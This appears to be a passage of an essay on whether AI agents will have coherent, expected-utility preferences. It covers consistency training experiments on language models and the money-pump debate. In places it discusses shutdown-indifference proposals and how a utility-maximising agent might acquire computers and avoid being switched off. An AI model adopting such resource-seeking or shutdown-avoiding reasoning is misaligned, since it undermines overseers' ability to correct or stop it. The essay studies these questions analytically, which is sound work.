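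A penalty of zero guarantees that some coherent objective fits all the answers that went into it, so no further test of the same answers could find a violation of the same standard. For the penalty based on Afriat's index, this guarantee holds only if none of the model's purchases would have cost exactly its budget on another occasion, because the index can miss a cycle that includes such a tie. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random rules out these ties in practice if the model always spends its whole budget. The guarantee doesn't extend to problems the model hasn't seen. Andrews suggests having a second model search for new problems that expose contradictions, and describing each problem in several ways so that the penalty also covers changes of wording.

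### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy tried something close to this on stated probabilities. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts and added a penalty equal to the profit an ideal trader could make from contradictions between a claim and its negation and between the Russian and English question formats.

In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, the contradictions shrank, but two of the four runs collapsed. A model can avoid losing to the trader by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation then add up to 1 and stay the same in every format. It can also give extreme answers that agree with one another but have little to do with the truth. He found both kinds of collapse.

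He then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth he knew. The table compares ten runs of this version with other ways of training the same model. It gives the median profit from claims and their negations and the average profit from the two formats, per unit of total stake:

| Training | Claim and negation | Two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.237 | 0.097 |
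| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The accuracy penalty on its own reduced contradictions between claims and their negations, but only the trader reduced contradictions between formats. The models trained with both got about 85% of new factual questions right, compared with 83% for those trained on facts only, so training for consistency didn't make them less accurate. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability.

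Training on facts alone made the model less consistent on a pattern it wasn't trained on. Dragonevskiy checked comparisons that form a chain, such as "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Cal" and "Ann is older than Cal". The average profit from these rose from 0.004 to 0.020 after training on facts, but fell to 0.0015 with the trader. Evidently, teaching a model individual facts doesn't ensure that its other answers will be consistent with each other.

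He also replaced the ideal trader with a small network that had to find profitable bets among decoys. The network learned to put about 75% of its budget on the profitable bets, and the model it trained was about as consistent as the one trained with the ideal trader. A trader that can find bets itself is useful because nobody can list every logical relation between the sentences in ordinary text.

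The results were less reliable at 7 billion parameters. The profit from the two formats fell by about half, just short of his target, and one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Four more runs with adjusted settings all avoided collapse, but there were only two runs per setting. He found that the 7B model was almost certain about most claims even before this training. A model that answers 0 or 1 to nearly everything can pass many consistency tests without having thought-out probabilities, so its low inconsistency scores may be misleading.

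The preprint has one author and no outside peer review, and he kept his own record of which criteria he fixed in advance. The questions came from a small set of templates. When he repeated the experiment on another model, Phi-3.5-mini, and tested it with a new phrase for "not", the profit was still about 24 times lower than without the trader, though higher than with the phrase used in training. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over to open-ended conversation, or from stated probabilities to trades.

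Correcting the answers afterwards takes less compute, but it didn't reliably help. When Dragonevskiy adjusted the original model's probabilities to remove contradictions, the share it got right rose from 53% to 61% for claims and negations but fell from 50% to 47% for pairs of wordings. Such corrections can always lower the average squared error, but they can also reduce the number of correct answers. Suppose a model gives a false claim a probability of 0.9 in one wording and 0.45 in another. Averaging them gives 0.675 for both, which lowers the average squared error from 0.51 to 0.46 but turns the one correct verdict into a mistake.

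### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

A model can also learn consistency by imitation. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the predictions of a program that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. According to Andrews, the models had failed to apply the rule correctly before this training, improved dramatically, and kept some of the improvement on new tasks. In Filbry and colleagues' protein game, such a program would show the model the correct probabilities after each measurement.

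The teacher needs starting probabilities and the probability of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis, so the method is easiest to apply to artificial tasks. A model trained this way may still start from poor probabilities in the real world, even if it updates them correctly.

Training sometimes improves consistency without targeting it. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts and found fewer contradictions on a standard set of consistency checks. Training on facts alone had the opposite effect in Dragonevskiy's study. The forecasting reward may have done better because it covered a wider range of questions or because it rewarded well-judged uncertainty, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

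### Consistent about what?

None of these methods improves a model's aims. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory with terrible probabilities and a terrible utility function. If a model's aims are harmful, removing its inconsistencies may help it pursue them without wasting resources.

A developer also has to choose which axioms to enforce, which Andrews calls a substantive decision. His joint test of probabilities and preferences would penalise an agent that avoids bets with unknown odds, as many people do in Ellsberg's example. Some developers might want that caution in a system that faces real uncertainty. They could use a weaker standard that allows it, such as one that lets the agent judge each option by the worst of several plausible probability distributions. Developers might also want to allow the preferences of the risk-weighted agent that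 makes both Allais choices, if they agree with Buchak that those preferences are reasonable.

Training can also remove preferential gaps. An agent with a gap between two baskets of goods might buy either, so its purchases can look cyclic, and a penalty on cycles would push it to rank the baskets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even learning a reward from people's choices makes sense only where those people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Losing such gaps would undermine Thornley's shutdown proposal, in which an agent is trained to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. The agent could lose that feature if its developers later penalised every choice that fits no utility function.

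## Whether capable AI agents will avoid exploitation

Developers may not need to penalise inconsistency deliberately. According to a well-known argument about AI, ordinary efforts to build capable agents will remove it. The reasoning is that an agent is to some extent incompetent if it pays for what it could have kept for free. If the argument works, we can predict that very capable agents will be consistent, even before anyone builds them.

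### The argument and its history

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2007. He expected a self-improving AI to remove any pattern of preference that would cause it to lose resources without benefit, and he claimed that an agent with no such pattern must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument from 2015 onwards. The philosopher Adam Bales, who rejects it, breaks it down into three premises:

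- An agent whose preferences violate any of the four axioms is exploitable.
- Highly capable AI agents will not be exploitable.
- Knowing that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The first two premises, together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, imply that highly capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility. The last premise implies that this conclusion is useful.

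Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and critic of the argument, took it to imply that mathematics determines everything about a superintelligent system except its utility function. Any safety method that didn't work by changing the utility function would then be a waste of time.

The premise that every violation is exploitable has two gaps. No pump forces an agent with incomplete preferences to pay, and violating Continuity doesn't lead to a sure loss. Bales adds that an agent that violates Continuity may not be easy to exploit. Suppose a stranger promises an infinite reward in return for £100. An agent that values such a reward infinitely more than money would still consider whether giving £100 to this stranger, who is probably lying, is the best way to get it.

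A defender could use a formal model of agents that requires neither axiom. But such a model permits more kinds of behaviour, so it may predict very little. The argument is strongest for cyclic preferences, where the loss is clearest.

### The case for expecting consistency

Yudkowsky's version, in the Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, describes a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for each taxi ride. After three rides, the traveller is back in Berkeley and has lost $150.

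It takes no knowledge of decision theory to notice that an AI agent is wasting money on taxi rides that bring it back to where it started. The agent itself might notice and change its behaviour, or its programmers might notice the taxi bills. A reinforcement learning algorithm that rewarded the agent for the money it had left would also make the round trip less likely. In each case, consistency would be a by-product of removing a particular loss.

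Yudkowsky doesn't expect agents to be perfectly consistent, because that would take too much computation. An agent might, for example, give a mathematical claim a probability of 60%. If someone then asks how likely it is that the claim and a certain lemma are both true, the agent might say 80%, because the lemma suggests a way to prove the claim. These answers are inconsistent, since two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. The agent hadn't seen the connection until someone mentioned the lemma.

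He predicts that people won't be able to identify in advance any large inconsistency in a sufficiently optimised agent. If an inconsistency is simple enough for us to predict, the agent can find it too, and if it is harmful enough for us to care about, the agent will have a reason to remove it. This prediction is much more plausible than the claim that the agent will satisfy four axioms exactly.

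Arbital also lists several ways the prediction could fail. An inconsistency might never cause the agent a loss, so removing it wouldn't be worth even a little computing power. There might be a better alternative to expected utility theory that nobody has discovered. Or developers might run a fixed algorithm on an enormous amount of computing power and prevent it from modifying itself, which could produce an agent that was powerful but not highly optimised. On a related page, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any AI agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong and general pressure to perform well. He advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if agents turned out not to be coherent.

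Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways losses could push agents towards consistency. An agent might reform its own preferences, the process that produces agents might favour consistent ones, or consistent agents might outcompete the others.

Her argument depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on its dispositions to choose. In one example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. If the program's internal workings favour both a better membership and more money, but weigh them differently in each comparison, then it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly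 this sequence of deals.

Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

### When a loss leads to reform

A loss doesn't always make an agent change its preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the agent must respond to the loss by becoming more consistent, and it must be able to alter its preferences.

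An agent's own preferences don't clearly favour responding to a loss in this way. The traveller thought each taxi ride was worth more than $50, so it could conclude that three rides for $150 were a good deal. To conclude that it wasted the money, it would have to give more weight to the comparison between the whole trip and staying in Berkeley than to the three separate comparisons. Even then, it would have to decide which of the three preferences to give up.

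Developers don't have this difficulty, because they can judge the agent by their own preferences. But they will then train the agent towards what they want, which won't always make it consistent. Suppose an agent will pay up to $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays and up to $10 on other days. Its preferences are consistent, because it treats a red ball on a Tuesday as a different thing from a red ball on another day. An owner who would never pay $13 for a red ball still has a reason to retrain it. But the owner has no reason to remove a cycle in the agent's preferences among options the owner likes equally, as long as the agent spends nothing on switching between them.

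Competition doesn't always remove inconsistent agents either. In an online debate about Shah's argument, one participant imagined a classroom stock market where the students don't care about making money and only want share prices to show their favourite numbers, such as 666. Anyone who wanted to make money could easily profit from them. Another participant replied that the students would soon run out of money and the more consistent traders would then dominate the market.

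That reply works for agents that fund themselves from their own profits. If a company pays for an AI agent's computing power, the agent can go on making bad trades for as long as the company keeps it, which may be a long time if the agent writes excellent software and trades only occasionally.

### The benefits and costs of consistency

A purely hypothetical exploiter does no harm. To profit from an agent's cyclic preferences, someone has to know about them, want to take advantage of them, and control the options involved. For example, someone who doesn't have any of three rare minerals to trade can't exploit an agent's cyclic preferences among them.

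An agent can sometimes lose out even when no one is exploiting it. For example, if three things are in the same room and the agent always wants to be closer to the next one in a cycle, it might walk between them forever. But ordinary events like this will expose only the cycles the agent happens to run into, whereas an adversary could search for others.

Preference cycles may be easier to find in AI agents than in people. Someone with a copy of a model's parameters could privately test millions of offers to find a cycle, then exploit it in every deployed copy of the model. This makes consistency more valuable for an AI agent than for a person with the same preferences, especially if anyone can download the model.

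However, most real exploitation doesn't depend on cyclic preferences. Fraudsters give people false information, investors profit from knowing more than others, and powerful countries make threats. All of these methods can work on an expected-utility maximiser. For instance, it might buy a worthless mine if it believes a forged survey. An exploiter who finds no cycle in an agent's preferences can try fraud, so making the preferences consistent may not save the owner much money. The owner might do better to spend the same effort on teaching the agent to check documents.

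Consistency also takes computation. An agent that describes the world using 30 yes-or-no facts distinguishes more than a billion possible states, and each further fact doubles the number. For a detailed enough description, no computer could calculate expected utilities by going through every state. Acting *as if* it had done the calculation doesn't help the agent, since its dispositions would have to contain the answers. It can use a coarser description or an approximation, but then it may overlook differences that matter or make somewhat inconsistent choices.

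Eric Drexler, who writes about advanced AI, has suggested designing AI systems to use little computing power as a safety measure. Such systems might have to tolerate more inconsistency. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and a developer who ignored the limit could gain an advantage over competitors.

### Companies, countries and animals

Some successful organisations use procedures that can produce cyclic preferences. Company boards often decide by majority vote, and a board of three can have the same circular majorities as Ana, Ben and Chloe. In a democracy, one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Companies and countries face fierce competition, so Bales takes their survival as evidence that the losses from cycles are small or that the procedures' benefits make up for them.

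This evidence is weak, because a board can prevent most losses by controlling which proposals come to a vote and by refusing to reopen old decisions. Majority voting also lets people who disagree work together, a benefit that a single agent might not need, although an AI agent that served several groups of users might benefit from something like voting too. Still, the evidence does show that competition can leave a possible cycle in place for a very long time.

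Greater intelligence might even make consistency harder. Psychologists have found that many other animals at least approximately satisfy axioms that people violate. A buyer who compares laptops by price, weight and battery life has more opportunity to form cyclic preferences than an animal that compares meals only by size. If a more capable AI agent draws finer distinctions, it will have more comparisons to keep consistent and may find its mistakes harder to detect.

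*Contra "Strong Coherence"* says that neither humans nor any other animals have the strong coherence of an expected-utility maximiser, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce it. This may be compatible with the evidence about animals, because a pigeon's choices between amounts of grain might satisfy the axioms even if the pigeon doesn't pursue one goal in everything it does. The same could be true of a language model that ranks investment portfolios consistently but not moral wrongs.

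### Designing a successor

AI systems can also help to build other AI systems, for example by generating training data. An agent with cyclic preferences may have a reason not to give its successor better preferences, though one might expect it to.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must disagree with it about at least one pair. If the successor ranks A above B and B above C, it also prefers A to C and will pay to exchange C for A. The original agent prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor has paid for a worse outcome.

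Bales uses this case to show that consistency has a cost for the original agent. Whether the cost is worth paying depends on the situations the successor will face. Suppose it will either hold C and get one chance to buy A, or hold A and face the Upfront Money Pump. The table shows how three possible successors would end up:

| Successor | Holds C and can buy A | Faces the Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
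| Has the same cycle and looks ahead | C | A− |
| Ranks A above B above C | A− | A |
| Has the same cycle and sticks to a plan | C | A |

If the two situations are equally likely, a successor that copies the cycle gives equal chances of C and A−, while the transitive successor gives equal chances of A and A−. The original agent prefers C to A, so if it satisfies Independence here, it would choose the copy. It would choose the transitive successor only if money pumps were common enough.

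But the resolute successor is better than both by the original agent's standards, because it never makes an exchange that the original agent dislikes and it doesn't pay in the pump. An agent that wanted to protect its successor from exploitation might therefore make the successor resolute without removing its cyclic preferences.

The argument assumes that the original agent cares which of A, B and C comes about, regardless of who causes it. If the agent cares only about what it holds itself, its successor's exchanges don't matter to it. Human developers who don't share the agent's cyclic preferences also have no such reason to preserve them.

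### What changes when training produces the preferences

The argument that capable agents will be consistent depends on some process detecting the losses that inconsistency causes. Training can correct only losses that occur during training and lower the agent's score, so an agent may be consistent in familiar situations but inconsistent in new ones.

Even in training, the pressure to avoid exploitation can be very weak. Suppose a cycle costs an agent $1 in one task out of every 100,000. Removing it would raise the agent's average return by a thousandth of a cent per task, while learning to save one cent on every task would raise it by a thousand times as much. The loss from the cycle might also be too small for the training algorithm to distinguish from random variation between attempts.

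Frequent losses are easier to correct, but the correction may not remove the cyclic preferences. Suppose a purchasing agent often trades laptops in a circle during training and gets a lower score each time. It could learn never to buy back something it recently sold. This rule would stop the circular trades without changing which laptop the agent would choose from any pair. The agent would still lose money in the Upfront Money Pump, because it would be paying a small fee to keep a laptop it already has, not buying one back.

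Broader training makes such narrow rules less useful. It may instead favour an agent that scores each option, like the network that counted the coins in each box. Such an agent could remain consistent in unfamiliar situations, but what it valued there might be very hard to predict, since training would have tested its scores only on familiar options.

Developers might also want an agent to be inconsistent. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley suggested that an AI system could deal with uncertainty about morality by choosing a moral theory at random for each decision. Its choices could then conflict from one decision to the next. But the system might not stay inconsistent. If it chose a theory on which it should stop choosing at random, it could make itself follow that theory permanently.

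### A push towards consistency

These points count against the premise that capable agents will not be exploitable, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that agents tend to become more consistent where inconsistency often harms them or the people who control them. A trading agent that makes thousands of exchanges a day probably won't keep cyclic preferences that lose it money every hour. We have much less reason to expect the same agent to be consistent when it chooses between two risks that neither it nor its developers have encountered.

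Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace points out that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She doesn't treat this as a reliable guide to AI, because well-designed computers have sometimes done quickly what evolution did slowly. AI Impacts acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to make a difference.

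The weaker claim also leaves open how an agent will avoid losses. An agent could do so by being resolute, following a few protective rules, or refusing offers from strangers, without coming any closer to maximising expected utility. A low rate of losses in deployment is therefore weak evidence that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Even if we knew that an agent acted as if it maximised expected utility, we couldn't rule out any behaviour without also knowing something about its utility function.

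An agent's preferences may not be cyclic even if its trades make them look that way. For example, an agent might start with an apple and pay a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It may want a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If it gets 1 unit of utility each time it has the food it wants and loses 0.01 for each penny, the three trades give it 2.97, while keeping the apple would have given it only 1.

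In 2018, Shah described a way to do this for any behaviour at all. For any action *a* and any history *h* of events up to that point, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy selects *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets the highest possible score at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway. If departing from its policy once would let it run for longer and earn more points, we can stop awarding points after the first departure. A robot that only twitches at random is an expected-utility maximiser by this definition, and so is a program that always picks the option labelled "A".

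Shah concluded that the money-pump literature can't show that an advanced AI will be *goal-directed*, in the ordinary sense of steering the world towards some result. So it also can't show that the AI will seek power or resist shutdown. He agreed that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligent twitching robot, but that is a fact about developers and doesn't follow from the axioms.

His construction doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their axioms cover an agent's choices between many pairs of prospects, including gambles, while a record of behaviour contains only one course of events. If we knew how the agent would choose between gambles over whole histories, we might find that it violated the axioms. Shah accepted a similar point about counterfactual behaviour, but replied that we still couldn't tell from this whether the agent was dangerous.

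### Limiting what an agent can care about

To predict an agent's behaviour, we have to limit the utility functions it might have. One simple limit is to assume that the agent cares only about *states* of the world, meaning how things are at a given moment, and not about how they came about. The traveller who pays $150 to return to Berkeley then gains nothing that could justify the payment, because being in Berkeley is the same state before and after the trip.

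The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in 2019 that this limit excludes many reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment might not show whether she has succeeded, since records can be lost or forged. Someone who wants to play a whole song also cares about a sequence of events, and wouldn't be satisfied with reaching the final note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who keep promises or refuse to lie usually care about what they did as well as what resulted.

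But if agents can care about any feature of a whole history, the traveller may like going round in circles. Restricting preferences to states isn't always enough either, because an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without violating the axioms. Ngo found no good argument that advanced AI systems must have preferences over states.

The writer Wei Dai proposed a limit between these two, which treats two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents is likely to distinguish between them. Developers, training algorithms and markets respond to a difference of $150 but not to which random pattern a robot twitches in, so no utility function over these outcomes could favour the robot's exact pattern. With this limit, the prediction that agents won't pay for pointless round trips again rules out some behaviour.

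Ngo replied that the argument then depends mostly on facts about what developers and markets care about. If we already know that training rewards an agent for delivering parcels, we can predict without the axioms that it will try to deliver parcels. Yudkowsky has a similar picture of training but draws a different conclusion. He argues that almost any training environment that scores later outcomes will penalise agents for going round in circles, so the mere possibility of an agent that loves going in circles is irrelevant.

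These positions differ less than they seem to. The argument needs reasons to think that an agent will care about outcomes and that, if it does, it will pursue them consistently. Money pumps bear on whether it will be consistent. Current training gives some support to the claim that it will care about outcomes, since developers already reward agents for completing long tasks. But an agent rewarded for outcomes may care about other things too. It might refuse to lie, or follow instructions even when doing so defeats their purpose.

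### From possible behaviour to likely behaviour

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Shah showed that no behaviour is impossible for an expected-utility maximiser, but Grace suggests that some kinds of behaviour may still be much more likely than others, which might be the missing connection.

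She asks what preferences an inconsistent agent would probably adopt if it became consistent. Suppose it is indifferent between a red ball and anything from ten to fifteen blue balls. It might start valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones. It is much less likely to start caring about one particular sequence of red and blue purchases, although that would also make it consistent. The new agent would be very similar to the old one but would pursue its goals more effectively because it would waste less. Similarly, a company that replaces its chief executive every week, alternating between one who expands into textiles and one who cuts everything but the main business, will achieve less than a company that keeps either one.

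This reply is persuasive about agents that already pursue recognisable results, but less so about an agent that starts with no goals, only tendencies to respond to certain prompts in certain ways. Grace acknowledges that the pressure may not apply directly to such an agent, though its makers might still reform it for their own reasons.

Bales suggests two further sources of evidence about the utility functions of future agents. If developers keep using methods like today's, we can study what those methods produce. We might also expect simple utility functions, because they take less computation. For example, an agent might get 1 unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, whenever and wherever it wins. There is always another game to win, so the agent has a reason to acquire more computers and to avoid being switched off. This alarming prediction comes mostly from the assumption that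 the agent's utility increases without limit as it wins more games.

Expected utility theory can still help us predict an agent's behaviour once we know what the agent cares about. Suppose a delivery agent cares only about how many parcels it delivers and how much fuel it uses. It burns three litres to deliver an extra parcel in one district but refuses to burn one litre to deliver an extra parcel in another. If it skipped the first parcel and delivered the second, it would deliver just as many parcels and save two litres. The theory therefore predicts that a consistent agent which could see both options wouldn't behave this way. If the agent did, we would have to find out whether it had made a mistake or also cared about which district got its parcels.
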